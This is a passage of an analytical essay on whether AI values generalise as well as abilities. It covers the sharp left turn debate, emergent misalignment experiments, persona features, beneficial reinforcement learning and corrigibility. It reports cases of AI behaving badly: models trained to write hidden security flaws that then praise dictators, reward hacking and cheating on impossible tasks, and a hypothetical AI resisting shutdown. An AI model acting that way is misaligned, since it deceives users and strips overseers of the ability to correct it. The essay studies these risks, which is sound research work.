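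Yudkowsky concludes that abilities will generalise further than good values, because the ability to understand and influence the world has a fairly simple core and good values have no equivalent. The memory example supports the claim about values but doesn't show that all abilities share one core. The argument doesn't require them to, only that the world corrects mistakes of fact but not mistakes about what to want.

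### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), tells this as a story about an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to leave a video game when certain characters tell it to, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions well, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology. Its training not to fool itself about bad news still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but its training to accept being switched off stops working, because being switched off gets in the way of nearly every goal. Soares calls this moment the sharp left turn.

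He compares good thinking to a well that many kinds of training slide into, but the well doesn't determine what goals the thinking serves. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish for descendants. Once people could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

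Soares's claim is hard to test in advance, as he admits. Good answers to moral questions don't count against it, because an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the levels. AI's recent mathematical results don't settle the matter, since his scenario requires mastery of subjects like psychology.

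Pope rejects the evolutionary evidence because he attributes the sudden human leap to culture and thinks AI training has no equivalent. He estimates that a brain makes at least 1.2 billion small adjustments in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of human learning survived in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

Pope also denies that condom use shows what happens when a trained mind meets a new situation. Modern people have brains that learned in modern surroundings from the start, so they are more like a second training run than a trained system in a new setting. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't affect the problem of the thirteenth weight, because that problem doesn't depend on evolution.

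To show that alignment methods keep working as AI advances, Pope lists eight methods and eleven capability advances, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. But most of these advances, such as more efficient arithmetic and better use of training data, are small compared with the leap that Soares fears. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* adds that being able to explain one event in human history doesn't justify rejecting evolution as evidence altogether.

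Steven Byrnes, who reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope explains how people pass on ideas but not how they pick the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data, because they can tell whether an idea is coherent. Lean gives AI a substitute for this judgement in mathematics, but AI has no such substitute for running a business or for moral philosophy.

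The judgement Byrnes describes resembles the learned sense of where to look, which might be part of a shared core. An AI that had it in every subject could go far beyond its training, much as Soares expects. Byrnes, who is mostly pessimistic, thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different systems, one that learns on its own and one that learns under close supervision.

### Is judging easier than doing?

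AI researcher Beren Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky's in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that it is much easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, just as it is easier to check a proof than to find one. Young children know when things aren't going the way they want long before they can do much about it. Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them and is typically a small addition to a much larger network. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people constantly write about their values.

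Millidge also argues that caution is easy with values. An AI that is unsure whether people would like something can assume that they wouldn't, but it can't deal with uncertainty about how to build a bridge that way. Such caution would solve the memory problem if the AI noticed its uncertainty. An AI that had adopted the simplest rule would not notice, because as far as it could tell, memories had nothing to do with value.

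The comparison with proofs is also less reassuring than it looks, because a proof checker has the complete rules of the system, while an AI that judges outcomes has to learn the standard from examples. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that the main problem isn't AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want. Millidge himself says that a powerful system could find and exploit flaws in a weaker reward model, and that he doesn't fully understand how to make a system act on the values it has learned. His argument gives good reason to expect that future AI will understand human values, but less reason to expect that it will follow them.

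### When bad behaviour spreads

Experiments since 2025 suggest that values in language models are more connected than the picture of 13 separate weights implies. In that year Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. Some of these models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how 6,000 examples of such code were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

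This effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains that it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational version used nearly the same flawed code, so the effect apparently depended on what the code implied about its author. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that the effect can also come from reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by cheating.

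One explanation is that the model changes character. Language models learn from text by and about many kinds of people, and someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code probably isn't honest about other things. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified internal features that fine-tuning had strengthened and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Turning up a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Adjusting such features made misaligned models behave almost normally again.

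Nadaf looked for the character before any bad training. He had a normal model read the same answers twice, once as if from a reckless speaker and once as if from a careful one, and recorded the pattern of differences in its internal activity. When he blocked this pattern during fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When he added it to the original model, they rose to as much as 45.4 per cent. However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been no bad behaviour to spread. All the results come from one fairly small model.

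Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a change of character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training data. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and data. Telling a model to act like an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. The internal changes from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were very similar in one model (0.77, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04).

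If there is a character, it isn't always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models that did harm described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play any character consistently.

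### A core of good conduct?

Good behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), trained two OpenAI models identically except for 5 per cent of the computing. One model spent that share on conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. It did better than the other model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent. In a related experiment, rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so rewarding the traits mattered, not just the extra practice at conversation.

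This looks like weak correlated coverage for values. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of 0.107, and the first principal component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, compared with about 15 to 21 per cent by chance. The average correlation between Ilić and Gignac's ability tests was 0.73. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's models are more alike than the 591 models in that study, which tends to lower correlations. Still, good conduct on one test clearly does little to predict good conduct on another.

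A learned character would explain why conduct spreads in both directions, but it differs from a core of ability. A few thousand examples can turn it bad, and practical failures won't correct it, because a bridge designed by a bad character can stand as well as one designed by a good character. It also comes from human writing, which may contain no character, good or bad, who has faced the issue that brings in the thirteenth value. And if good conduct fades on unfamiliar questions, as bad conduct did in Li and colleagues' work, it will be weakest where people have the least experience to judge it by.

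Some evidence suggests that developers can make a good character harder to change. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model that Jagadeesh and colleagues had trained on good conduct scored 0.08 lower on a general test of misalignment, where 1 is a perfect score, while a comparison model scored 0.36 lower. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

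### Smaller targets than human values

Even if human values have no simple core, a less ambitious goal for an AI might. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests three candidates: having no more impact than necessary, letting people correct it, and doing what people mean while avoiding anything they might not accept. An AI might handle 100 problems of one of these kinds well, then another 1,000 without further adjustment. If a central idea also seemed to explain its success, the developers might be done adjusting it, but the same record on decisions about human values would not justify that confidence.

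Low impact has a natural causal definition, in which an action's impact is the difference between what happens if the AI acts and what would have happened if it hadn't. Estimating that difference takes counterfactual reasoning, so an AI that was better at causal modelling could measure its impact better, and in this case more ability would help with safety. But it is difficult to decide which differences count. Deleting one medical record moves far fewer molecules than opening a window. A measure that ranks the deletion as more serious depends on a judgement about what matters to people, so it doesn't fully avoid the complexity of human values.

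Soares uses an example of Yudkowsky's to show how much such an AI would have to get right. It must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. The task requires both great ability, to copy the cells, and the restraint to do nothing else.

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about corrigibility in *AGI Ruin* than on Arbital. An AI fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterwards, and the same is true of nearly any goal. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people switch it off without trying to get itself switched off. Yudkowsky compares corrigibility to teaching an AI arithmetic with the single exception that 222 + 222 = 555. The better the AI understood arithmetic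 in general, the less likely it would be to keep the exception.

If Yudkowsky is right, a strong core of ability would work against correction. But his comparison with arithmetic is partly circular. 222 + 222 has only one answer, whereas he himself says that a mind can consistently have many different goals, and wanting to be open to correction could be one of them. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that recent models were still relatively weak on corrigibility, and that training on good conduct improved their corrigibility. However, they tested this in conversations, where a model has little to gain by resisting.

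### If abilities are only partly shared

Suppose proof and causal modelling have some things in common, such as a habit of checking one's work, but each also needs a lot of separate practice. A company could then build a strong prover that knew little about people, as long as it trained the system only on proofs. It could not easily keep a system that investigates real-world causes from learning about people, because people are among those causes.

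General models would be no safer without a shared core, since companies train them on both proof and causal reasoning. An AI that can manipulate people is dangerous whether or not it uses the same neurons to prove theorems. A shared core would matter more if someone wanted to remove a dangerous ability after training. Engineers could remove it without damaging other abilities in a system like Company A's, but not in a mind like the one in Thomson's model, where abilities share many of their parts.

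The argument about the thirteenth value doesn't depend on how abilities are related. An AI that had learned every skill separately could still be wrong about a value that had never come up.

The sharp left turn is much less likely to hold in its original form, because it requires many abilities to improve greatly at about the same time. If each ability improved only with its own practice, developers could see what an AI did with one before the next improved. But they might have little time to do so if each improved as quickly as ARC-AGI-3 scores did in 2026.
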